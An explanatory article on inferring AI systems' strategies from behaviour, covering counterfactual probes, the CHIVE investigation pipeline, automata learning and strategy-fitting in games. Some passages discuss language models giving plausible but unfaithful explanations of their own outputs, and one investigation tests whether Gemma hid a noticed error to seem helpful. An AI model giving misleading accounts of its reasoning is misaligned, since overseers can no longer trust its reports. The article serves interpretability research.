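# Building and Testing Behavioural Models of How AI Systems Use Concepts and Solve Problems

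## What is a behavioural model of an AI system's strategy?

A behavioural model of an AI system is a statement, rule or program that predicts what the system will do on inputs nobody has tried yet. Researchers build one using only the inputs the system received and the outputs it gave. They usually want to identify the system's strategy, which is the procedure it uses to get from an input to an answer, including the features of the input it relies on. Psychologists have long studied animals and people in a similar way. Many AI systems will also describe their own strategy when asked, which complicates the work because these fluent descriptions are sometimes false.

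### The systems under study

Most of these systems are language models. A language model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers adjusted during training. It takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

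The input text is the prompt, and the user often types only part of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that act in the world as a language model plus a "harness", the surrounding code that assembles prompts, calls tools and processes answers. A finding about such a system applies to the model and harness together, and may not hold for the same model in a different harness.

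The software normally picks each token by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can give different answers, and one answer is weak evidence. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks something other than the most likely token. Outsiders can't always change it. The companies' interfaces fixed it at 1.0 when Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected 30 responses to every prompt. When they asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a short animation script, it misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of the 30 responses. A behavioural model of Gemma should predict that rate, since no single answer is certain.

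Many language models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite theoretical results that a network of the usual design cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, but can use each step it writes in further computation. "Reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o1 have had extra training in using these steps. The steps look like a record of the model's strategy, but we need separate evidence to tell whether they are.

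*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) argues that behavioural experiments can still discover something even if a language model only ever predicts the next token, because token prediction is a mechanism and knowing it doesn't tell us the results in advance. That seems right, since two language models can both predict tokens and still treat the same sentence in opposite ways.

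### Concepts, and the places a model can live

A strategy may or may not use a particular concept. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev et al., 2023) defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task and leaves out irrelevant information. In the paper's example, someone who understands what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds, including birds they have never seen.

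In this field, a language model is the thing under study, and a behavioural model is someone's account of it. Such an account often starts as a mental model, which the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird defined in 1983 as an internal representation of an external reality that people construct to understand and reason about the world. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) uses his definition and cites Donald Norman's 1983 work for the study of people and computers. According to Johnson-Laird, a mental model need not consist of rules or be complete.

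Researchers use the term "mental model" loosely. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, complain that some studies use it interchangeably with "folk theories", and that interviews, free drawings and prediction tests are based on different assumptions about what a mental model is. This makes results from the different methods hard to compare.

Writing the model down removes some of this trouble. Anyone can apply the rule "The system labels a review positive when approving words outnumber disapproving ones", and two people who apply it to the same review will make the same prediction and can both see if it fails. Writing the model as a program leaves less room for interpretation.

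Neither the belief in the head nor the rule on paper describes what happens inside the network. Describing that would require the network's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes an input. Karvonen and colleagues explicitly define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that an experiment can test, not an account of the model's internal computation.

### One classifier and two hypotheses

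Suppose a classifier, a system that sorts inputs into categories, labels film reviews as positive or negative. It labels "a good film" positive. One hypothesis is that it recognises praise. Another is that it labels a review positive whenever approving words outnumber disapproving ones. Both hypotheses fit this observation and would fit thousands more like it.

If the classifier recognises praise, it should label "not a good film" negative, but if it counts words, it should label it positive, because "good" still scores one and "not" scores nothing. An input chosen to test a hypothesis in this way is a probe. This one is also a counterfactual, a changed version of an earlier input that shows whether the change alters the answer. The edit adds only one word, so little else could explain a different label.

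If the label stays positive, that is evidence against the praise hypothesis. The result fits counting but doesn't establish it, because a classifier that read only the last two words, "good film", would have given the same two answers. Separating that rule from counting requires another probe, such as "good acting, good music, bad film", where counting predicts "positive" and the last-two-words rule predicts "negative".

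If the classifier does count, it uses a shortcut, which is a rule that gives right answers on the tested cases without using the concept the test was meant to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small example, in which a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could therefore solve the task equally well by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but any of the three rules would have worked on those too, so the result didn't show which one it used. When the positions no longer matched the categories, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

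Researchers usually test a behavioural model by held-out prediction. They set aside some of the system's answers, build the model from the rest, and see how well it predicts the ones they set aside. The difficulty of this test depends on what they hold out. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers what a language model "believes" from some of its responses and uses that to predict others. It distinguishes an easier version of this task, in which the observer has already seen the same kind of action in other cases, from a harder one, in which the kind of action is new.

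### Predicting, naming the cause, describing the procedure

A behavioural model can succeed by predicting new behaviour, identifying what causes the behaviour, or describing the internal procedure that produces it. These kinds of success are easy to confuse.

Prediction is the least demanding, because a behavioural model can predict most answers correctly and still be wrong about the strategy. Suppose the film-review classifier counts words, but a researcher believes that it recognises praise and tests this on 1,000 held-out reviews. If the two rules disagree only on the 40 reviews that contain phrases like "not a good film", the researcher's behavioural model predicts 960 answers correctly, an accuracy of 96%. On 100 reviews that all contain such phrases, it would get every answer wrong.

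A model can even predict well from a feature that plays no part in producing the system's answers. If enthusiastic reviewers use a lot of exclamation marks, the rule "positive if there is an exclamation mark" might predict most of the classifier's labels, even if deleting every exclamation mark would change none of them. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a barometer, whose reading predicts the weather but doesn't cause it. To show that a feature causes an answer, someone has to change the feature and check whether the answer changes.

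Correctly identifying what causes a system's output does not establish which procedure the system uses. For example, two programs could both label reviews by counting approving and disapproving words. One keeps a running total as it reads. The other puts the approving words in one list and the disapproving words in another, then compares the lengths of the lists. In both programs, approving words cause the label "positive". The programs give the same label to every possible review, so editing a review can never reveal which program labelled it.

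*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) uses a term from philosophy of science, "phenomenal models", for models that capture reliable relations between inputs and outputs but leave the mechanism unspecified. By the standard that Carl Craver and David Kaplan proposed in 2011, a model gives a mechanistic explanation only if at least some of its variables and dependencies correspond to actual parts and causal relations in the system. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) similarly holds that predicting people's held-out choices, however accurately, does not explain the processes behind them.

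Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evidence about what happens inside an AI system, representational and mechanistic. Representational evidence shows that the network's activations encode certain information. For example, a second, small classifier may be able to tell from the activations whether a review contains a negation, but the network may never use that information. Mechanistic evidence comes from altering the activations and seeing whether the answer changes. It is stronger but scarce, partly because it requires access to the network's weights (the numbers fixed in training), which confines most such research to small models and narrow tasks. Behavioural tests don't require this access, so they work on any system that gives answers.

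### Performance and competence

A test score gives the number of right answers but doesn't predict which answers will be wrong, so it is not yet a behavioural model. It can also mislead people about what the system can do. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance from competence, and Millière and Rathkopf define both without saying that machines "know" things. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

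Good performance and competence can occur separately. A student may do well by cheating, or know the material and fail because of nerves. The counting classifier is like the student who cheats, because it would get an excellent score on ordinary reviews without recognising praise. A classifier that does recognise praise could still perform badly if it had to report its verdict in an elaborate format and kept getting the format wrong.

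Beger and colleagues found signs of both mismatches when they tested 2025 reasoning models on puzzles with coloured grids. The models had to infer a transformation from a few examples, apply it to a new grid and state the rule in words. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the correct output with a different rule, which took the least frequent values and returned the second smallest of them. The model had received the colours as arbitrary number codes, and its rule treated the order of the codes as meaningful. When the researchers presented the puzzles as images, accuracy fell sharply. At medium reasoning effort without tools, o3 dropped from 77.1% on text to 5.6% on images. Yet a substantial share of the rules that models stated for the images captured the intended idea, so accuracy understated the models' ability on those puzzles.

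An unfamiliar strategy is not necessarily a shortcut. Strategies should be judged by how far they generalise, and Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a solution merely because people would not solve the problem that way. In their example, a network that adds by looking up memorised sums isn't competent, because it fails on sums it has not stored, but one with a general method of its own is competent even if the method looks nothing like ours.

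### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the classifier is a language model, and someone asks why it labelled "a good film with good acting" positive. It replies that the reviewer admires the acting. A human reader might sensibly give the same reason, but it is a false explanation of the model's label if the model produced that label by counting the two occurrences of "good".

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that led to the model's output. They imagine a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on reasons that played no part in the forecast.

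Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge faithfulness by inspection would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For language models, the gap between plausibility and faithfulness may be wide by default. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these systems favours explanations that sound good over accurate ones.

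Faithfulness cannot be measured directly either, because nobody can observe the decision process itself. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Jacovi and Goldberg identify one such assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. The two counting programs are a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that a strict verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful" is too demanding, because any explanation simplifies, and they would prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness.

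### What people want such models for

People most often build a behavioural model of an AI system to know when to rely on it. Sanchez and colleagues describe a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, which tells version-control software what to leave out. The programmer may then send sensitive data to another company. For decisions like this, accurate prediction is often enough, at least while conditions stay familiar. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* argues that a purely predictive model can be enough when people can check it against outcomes, but that a new intervention requires some understanding of the mechanism.

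To correct a system's errors, engineers need to know what causes them. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differ between hospitals. It is useful to forecast that accuracy will drop at the next hospital, but an engineer would have to know about the token to cover it up. In the Gemma case, Karvonen and colleagues traced the error to the names of two parameters, "max" and "min". When they changed the names to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

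People also hope to learn from systems that outperform them, and Kim and colleagues propose that these systems should help people model them. Schut and colleagues searched the activations of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, for concepts missing from human games. They then showed four top grandmasters example positions with AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before in positions built on the same concepts. They learned these concepts from positions and moves, although the researchers had needed the network's activations to find them.

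## How is such a model built from probes and feedback?

Researchers build a behavioural model by repeating a short cycle of guessing and testing:

1. Observe a behaviour, and collect enough responses to measure how often it occurs.
2. Propose a cause.
3. Change one thing in the input that ought to matter if the proposal is right.
4. Collect a new batch of responses to the changed input.
5. Compare the two rates.
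6. If the rate didn't move as expected, revise the proposal and go back to step 3.
7. Once a proposal survives, try it on fresh cases that played no part in forming it.

The batches have to be fairly large because language models answer partly at random. Suppose a model makes some error half the time, and an edit to the prompt has no effect. The error rates in two batches of 30 responses will still typically differ by around 13 percentage points, and in two batches of 10 by around 22. With batches of these sizes, a fall from 50% to 40% is therefore very weak evidence that an edit worked.

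### CHIVE, an automated version

Karvonen and colleagues automated most of this cycle in CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline that uses language models to do the experimenter's work. It collects 30 responses from the model under study to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 then reads the responses to each prompt and rates how unexpected the behaviour is on a scale from 1 to 5. The pipeline investigates behaviours that score at least 3 and appear in at least 30% of the responses, since rarer behaviours are harder to tell from noise.

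At this point Opus also writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour and can be answered for any single response. After every edit to the prompt, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the question for each new response, and the share of "yes" answers is the rate. The question stays fixed, so the rates are comparable across edits and the investigator can't redefine the behaviour halfway through.

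Next, an Opus agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, receives a new batch of responses, sees how far the rate moved and chooses the next edit. In the more thorough version, with 10 to 15 experiments, the agent is told to refute the obvious competing hypotheses as well as confirm its own. The agent then writes a report listing the causes it found, the hypotheses it rejected and the measured effect of each edit.

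Finally, a judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. For the evaluation data, the pipeline averages five scores and keeps investigations with an average of at least 8. Karvonen and colleagues call the judge independent. It works separately from the investigator, but both are Opus 4.6, so a blind spot in that model could affect both stages.

Each such investigation costs about $1.90 in Opus fees, so running thousands is practical. Karvonen and colleagues used the results to test interpretability tools and to train models to predict their own behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a run of the same pipeline on another model, Qwen3.6-27B, with 10 responses per prompt.

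### The randomNum investigation

One behaviour CHIVE found is Gemma-3-27B's mistake about the random-number function in the animation script. The function, randomNum(max, min), takes a random fraction from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies it by max, rounds down, and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the rounding gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma went through these steps correctly, then usually summarised the range as 2 to 9, as if max were an upper limit.

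Opus tested several explanations. The parameter names or the surrounding code might have misled Gemma. Gemma might also have noticed something odd but not mentioned it, to seem helpful. Each rate below comes from 30 responses.

| Change to the prompt | Responses that misstate the range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename max to a, keep min | 17% |
| Keep max, rename min to offset | 7% |
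| Rename them to multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Rename them to range and offset | 20% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs in the function | 43% |

Renaming both parameters almost eliminated the error, but that result doesn't show which name was responsible. Replacing only "max" also nearly eliminated it, as did replacing only "min". A researcher who had tried just one of these single-name edits would have blamed the name it replaced. Together, the results show that Gemma usually makes the mistake only when both names are present. Changing one thing at a time is good practice, but it can mislead when two causes work jointly.

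The edit to "upper" and "lower" is the most interesting one because it triggered the same behaviour in 57% of responses. This suggests that the meaning of the names matters, not just the words "max" and "min". The edit is also the closest the investigation comes to a test on new cases. However, all the edits concern the same function, so we would need to try other functions before concluding that Gemma responds to parameter names this way in general.

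The surrounding code seems not to matter, because 93% and 87% differ by only two responses out of 30. The request to find bugs halved the error rate, yet Opus's report lists the hypothesis about hiding bugs as "refuted" because the error persisted at a substantial rate. The names are clearly the main cause, but the request also has an effect. It may simply make Gemma check its arithmetic.

### Which results to trust

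Karvonen and colleagues expect problems like this. They say that many of CHIVE's written explanations, however convincing, are probably partly wrong or miss an important cause. They never use these explanations as the correct answers in an evaluation. They use the measured outcomes instead, because anyone with access to the model can repeat an edit and count again. A weak investigator might choose uninteresting experiments, but the measured effect of each edit would still be valid.

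They therefore turn each investigation into up to four claims, each about whether one particular edit changes the rate by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard the claims in between. The claim about renaming the parameters is true because the rate changed by 83 points. The request to find bugs changed the rate by 44 points, so that claim would count as neither true nor false, which seems fairer than calling it "refuted".

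Even the outcomes depend on a language model's reading of each response. In the randomNum case, Sonnet had to answer "no" to the fixed question if Gemma gave the right range or gave no range. By that measure, 29 of 30 responses avoided the error after the renaming. According to Opus's report, Gemma identified the range correctly about 97% of the time, but the question didn't separate correct ranges from missing ones.

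Some claims are unsuitable for an evaluation, even when the measurement is sound, because the edit changed several things at once and nobody can tell which of them had the effect. The investigator may have tested several factors together, or accidentally altered something else while rewriting a long transcript. CHIVE has a language model compare the original and edited prompts, without seeing the result, and flag these confounded edits. This filter removes about a tenth of the claims.

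Another problem is that some behaviour is unstable. In one example, trivial edits to the prompt change the name of a story's main character from "Sarah" to "Anna". The change is real, but nobody could have predicted it from what we currently know about the model. To catch these cases, Karvonen and colleagues describe each edit by its intent, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and have an agent run the experiment again. If the effect depended on the exact wording of the original edit, it may not reappear. About 90% of claims pass this test.

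The strictest filter removes claims whose proposed mechanism is vague, such as a model choosing a character's name whenever a story contains three particular elements. It discards between a third and two-thirds of the claims. For Gemma, all the filters and a step that balanced true and false claims reduced the set from 4,433 claims to 1,294. The remaining cases tend to have clear, specific causes. In one, a user asked Gemma about the goals of streamers on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing that default eliminated the behaviour. CHIVE can find causes like this, but we can't infer from the filtered set how much of a model's odd behaviour has such a cause.

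### Probes that can refute the guess

The cycle also fails if the investigator chooses probes that could never prove the guess wrong. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) showed how easily people do this. Wason told 29 psychology students that 2, 4, 6 conformed to a rule, and asked them to discover it by writing triples of their own. After each triple, he said whether it conformed. The students were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

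Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. Twenty-two announced a wrong rule, and one announced none. One 19-year-old tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four conformed, and she announced that the rule was to add two each time. Her triples fitted both her rule and Wason's, so she couldn't have learned from the answers which was right.

To refute her guess, she needed a triple that broke it but fit the real rule, such as 1, 4, 9. A triple that broke the real rule wouldn't necessarily have helped. For example, Wason would have said "no" to 6, 4, 2, but her guess also predicts that answer. After four wrong announcements, she tried 1, 4, 9 and then found the rule.

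The six successful students tried an average of 8.0 triples before announcing a rule, compared with 3.68 for those whose first rule was wrong. For each triple that agreed with their own stated reasons, the successful students tried an average of 1.79 that did not, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Wason concluded that few intelligent adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a task doesn't look scientific. His results suggest that this can change, because ten of the 13 students who announced exactly one wrong rule got the next one right. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) reports that students consistently tried to disconfirm hypotheses when assessing them was their only task, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with them. This may be a reason to give the two jobs to different people or different models. In CHIVE the same agent does both, and the judge only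 reviews the experiments afterwards.

### The formal ideal: learning a machine exactly

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) proved that a learner who follows this cycle always finds the right answer when the machine is a finite automaton. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and reads a string one letter at a time. Each letter moves it to a state that depends only on the letter and the current state. When the string ends, the automaton accepts or rejects it according to the state it has reached.

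Angluin's algorithm, L\*, uses two kinds of question. A membership query checks whether the machine accepts a particular string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed complete model of the machine is correct. If it isn't, the reply includes a counterexample, a string that the proposed model gets wrong. Wason's students made a weaker sort of equivalence query when they announced a rule, because he told them only whether they were right.

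For example, a sealed box might take strings made of the letters a and b, and accept those in which the number of a's is a multiple of 3, including zero. The learner doesn't know this rule. It tries the empty string, then "a", then "b", and the box rejects only "a". The box must therefore have at least two states, because the empty string and "a" give different results. Next the learner tries "aa" and "ab". The box rejects both, so for now they look the same as "a".

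All five answers fit a two-state machine that starts in an accepting state, moves to a rejecting state at the first a, and stays there. This machine, which accepts only strings with no a, is the learner's first guess. The learner submits it as an equivalence query and receives the counterexample "aaa", which the box accepts but the guess rejects.

A learner that tested only strings the box should accept under this guess, such as "b", "bb" and "bbb", would never have found the mistake. Wason's students missed their mistakes for the same reason.

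The counterexample also shows where the guess went wrong. The learner had treated "a" and "aa" as leading to the same state because the box rejected both. If they did, adding another a to each would have to produce the same verdict. But "aa" is a reject and "aaa" is an accept. The learner therefore adds the suffix "a" as a second test for every string in its table:

| String | Verdict on the string | Verdict after adding "a" |
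|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject |
| a | reject | reject |
| aa | reject | accept |
| aaa | accept | reject |

The rows for "a" and "aa" now differ, while the row for "aaa" matches the one for the empty string. That leaves three distinct rows, which the learner turns into three states. Each a moves the machine to the next state in a cycle of three, and each b leaves it where it is. An equivalence query confirms that this second guess is correct. After trying 14 different strings of at most five letters, the learner has a model that is right for strings of any length.

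The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* show that a close variant of the algorithm needs at most *m* equivalence queries and about *m* log₂ *n* + *m*²(1 + *k*) membership queries, where *m* is the number of states in the smallest correct machine, *k* is the number of letters in the alphabet, and *n* is the length of the longest counterexample. For the box, with counterexamples of three letters, that means at most three guesses and about 32 strings.

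A model is much easier to build when the builder can choose the probes. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) notes that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a fixed set of accepted and rejected strings is NP-hard in general, which means no known efficient method always works. Someone who has only a log of a system's past answers faces this problem. According to the review article *Model Learning*, the most efficient algorithms in use still follow Angluin's approach.

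### When nobody can certify the guess

The guarantee depends on someone who can answer equivalence queries. Not even the company that trained a real AI system can do this, because nobody knows how the system would respond to every possible prompt. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes a practical substitute, in which the learner draws inputs at random and checks the guess against the system's response to each one. If the guess fails, the learner has a counterexample. If it passes every test, the learner accepts it, at some risk of being wrong.

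If a rule is wrong on a share *e* of inputs, each random test misses the fault with probability 1 − *e*, and *q* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *e*)^*q*. A rule that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 300 tests with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. A rule that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs passes 300 tests about 74% of the time, and the researcher would need roughly 3,000 tests to bring that down to 5%.

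Testing more guesses raises the risk of accepting a wrong one. If a researcher proposes 20 wrong rules, and each has a 5% chance of surviving its test, the chance that at least one survives is about 64%. Angluin keeps the total risk small by setting the number of samples separately for each successive guess. Testing language models also takes more responses because their answers vary. If a behavioural model predicts rates, and measuring each rate takes 30 responses, 300 tests require 9,000 responses.

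This assurance covers only the kind of inputs the researcher sampled. The "1%" in the calculation is 1% of inputs from a particular source, weighted by how often that source produces them. In the film-review example, the praise hypothesis was wrong on 4% of ordinary reviews but on every review containing a phrase like "not a good film". A large random sample of ordinary reviews would measure the 4% accurately but would not show that the hypothesis fails far more often on a website where reviewers constantly use such phrases.

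### What happened with recurrent networks

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) showed how much random testing can miss in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. They applied L\* to recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers at each step. This list is rather like an automaton's state, but it can take a vast number of values.

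They could easily answer membership queries by running the network on the string. For equivalence queries, they grouped the network's internal states into a small number of clusters to build a second, rough model of the network. They then looked for a string on which this model and L\*'s proposed model disagreed, and ran the network on it. If L\*'s model was wrong, they had a counterexample. If the rough model was wrong, they split one of its clusters and continued. The search isn't purely behavioural because it uses the network's activations, although they settled every disagreement by checking the network's output.

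The method worked well on simple tasks. Weiss and colleagues trained seven networks on the Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages whose automata have at most five states, and recovered the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds.

They also trained two networks to recognise balanced parentheses, and both reached 100% accuracy on about 44,600 training strings. Each automaton that L\* proposed handled parentheses nested one level deeper than the last. With the guided search, L\* reached a depth of eight for both networks within the 400-second limit. When random sampling supplied the counterexamples, L\* reached only depth two for one network and three for the other. The guided search also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks wrongly accepted, which random sampling did not.

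Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. In 1.6 seconds, the guided search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The test strings were valid addresses and invalid strings made by altering valid ones, so perfect accuracy on them was weak evidence that the network would classify other inputs correctly. Weiss and colleagues report that they often found simple errors in networks with perfect test scores.

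The method also has limits. For the same network, L\* produced a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small automaton to represent. The network may also differ from both L\*'s automaton and the rough model even when those two agree completely.

*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* extends these ideas from recurrent networks to transformers, the design behind current language models. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues (2026) combine automata learning with abstraction guided by a language model to discover the strategies of AI agents. Noise remains a serious obstacle to using L\* in its original form, because the algorithm treats every answer as final. A single atypical response can make two identical states look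 different, and a language model sampled at temperature 1.0 will eventually produce one.

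## How can a strategy be written as a program and fitted to choices?

Because language models answer partly at random, researchers can write the strategy as a program that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of a single answer. Psychologists and economists already use this method to study how people play simple games.

### From past moves to probabilities

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, use this method to study repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. They define a behavioural model as a function that runs once after every round:

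φ(own move, opponent's move, reward, memory; θ) → (probabilities for the next move, new memory)

The memory stores the information from earlier rounds that the model uses. θ stands for the parameters, which are adjustable numbers such as the player's learning rate.

In a very simple model of this kind, a player repeats their last move with probability *s*, and otherwise picks one of the other two moves at random. Suppose a player makes ten choices, repeating six times and switching four times. If *s* is 0.6, the model gives each repeat a probability of 0.6 and each particular switch a probability of 0.2. The probability of the whole sequence, called the model's likelihood, is 0.6⁶ × 0.2⁴, or about 7.5 in 100,000. A rival model that gives every move a probability of 1/3 has a likelihood of (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 in 100,000, so the sequence is about 4.4 times as probable under the repeating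 model.

Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable:

| Value of *s* | Likelihood, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 1/3 (the same as random play) | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 |

The likelihood shrinks with each move, so researchers often convert it to a typical probability per move (the geometric mean). In this example, the geometric mean is 0.387 for the repeating model and 0.333 for random play. For programs with many parameters, a computer starts from random values and adjusts them in small steps that raise the likelihood. Wang and colleagues repeat this from up to ten starting points, since a single search can stop before reaching the best values.

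A model with more parameters can nearly always fit the same data better, whether or not it is closer to the truth. Suppose we let *s* differ after wins, losses and ties, and our player happened to repeat after all four wins, one of four losses and one of two ties. The best-fitting values are then 1, 0.25 and 0.5, and the likelihood rises to about 165 in 100,000, which is 22 times higher than before. But the model now gives switching after a win a probability of zero, so if the player does this even once in new data, the likelihood of that data is zero. The model has overfitted, which means that its parameters reflect chance patterns in the ten moves it was fitted to.

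Cross-validation, a form of held-out prediction, guards against this. In the two-fold version, researchers split the games in half, fit the parameters on each half, score them on the other half, and average the two scores.

### People and language models at rock-paper-scissors

Wang and colleagues started from an existing dataset in which 411 people made 129,087 choices playing rock-paper-scissors against simple bots. Each game lasted 300 rounds, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Seven of the 15 bots followed a fixed rule with 90% probability, such as always moving from rock to paper to scissors. The other eight counted patterns in the player's moves, predicted the next move and played the one that would beat it.

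Four language models then played the same bots in November and December 2025: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, a model with openly available weights. Each model played every bot 20 times and made 90,000 choices.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did, mainly because they found the bots' patterns sooner. People eventually reached similar win rates against the fixed-rule bots. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the hardest of these bots, and GPT OSS 120B played worse as its games went on.

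The comparison isn't entirely even. The language models received a written record of the game so far before every move, and an instruction to "consider the opponent's strategy". People saw the result of each round as it happened and had to remember the earlier rounds.

### Searching for the program

A psychologist would normally write a model by hand and use the data only to set its parameters. Wang and colleagues also searched for the program itself, using AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search tool:

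1. Start with a program that gives every move the same probability.
2. Show Gemini 2.5 Flash a parent program, some earlier programs and their scores, and ask it for an edit that would improve the parent.
3. Fit the new program's parameters, of which there can be at most ten.
4. Score the program on its cross-validated likelihood and its simplicity.
5. Use the scores to guide the next round of edits.

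The measure of simplicity is Halstead effort, a rough estimate of how hard code is to understand. It multiplies a program's volume by its difficulty:

- volume = (*N*₁ + *N*₂) × log₂(*n*₁ + *n*₂)
- difficulty = (*n*₁ / 2) × (*N*₂ / *n*₂)

*N*₁ and *N*₂ are the total numbers of operators (such as +) and operands (such as variable names), and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of distinct operators and operands. The line "x = a + b" has an effort of about 12, and "x = a + b × a" about 36. Small additions can therefore increase effort a lot, and they are justified only if they make the program more accurate.

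Wang and colleagues searched for programs using only the odd-numbered games and kept the even-numbered ones for evaluation. Many programs of very different complexity predicted almost equally well. To interpret the results, the researchers therefore picked the simplest of those whose likelihood was within 0.005 of the best. They used the evaluation games to make this choice, so the chosen programs' scores may be slightly too high.

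They compared AlphaEvolve's best-fitting programs with three baselines:

| Baseline | What it assumes | Fit compared with AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | The player chooses each move with probability 1/3, which leaves no pattern to exploit | Worse for people and all four language models, with a likelihood of exactly 1/3 each time |
| Experience-weighted attraction | The player learns from rewards and from what other moves would have earned, separately for each history of the last two rounds | Significantly worse for people and all four language models (p < 0.001) |
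| Recurrent neural network | Almost nothing in advance, since the network learns patterns from the data | About equal for people and GPT OSS 120B, worse for both Gemini models and GPT-5.1 |

The simplest good program for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, meaning it typically gave Gemini's actual move a probability of about 49%, compared with 33% for random guessing. When Wang and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by ten, the score fell only to 0.462.

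Experience-weighted attraction is a serious competitor because economists designed it for people learning in repeated games. The neural network is a useful comparison because it can pick up patterns that no theorist thought of. It is hard to interpret, but a readable program that fits the choices as well as it does has probably not missed much. However, the networks here had only 8 or 16 units per layer, and a different network might have found more.

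### What the programs do

The program for people works with a table of 27 stored values. They represent how good each of the three moves seems, given the player's own previous move and the opponent's recent moves. After each round, it does the following:

1. Convert the result into a subjective reward, with separate fitted values for a win, a tie and a loss.
2. Shift the stored value of the move just played towards that reward. The program learns at one rate when the result is better than expected and at another when it is worse. All the stored values also fade over time.
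3. Update a running tally of how often the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors, giving recent moves more weight.
4. Use the tally to look up the values of the three possible next moves.
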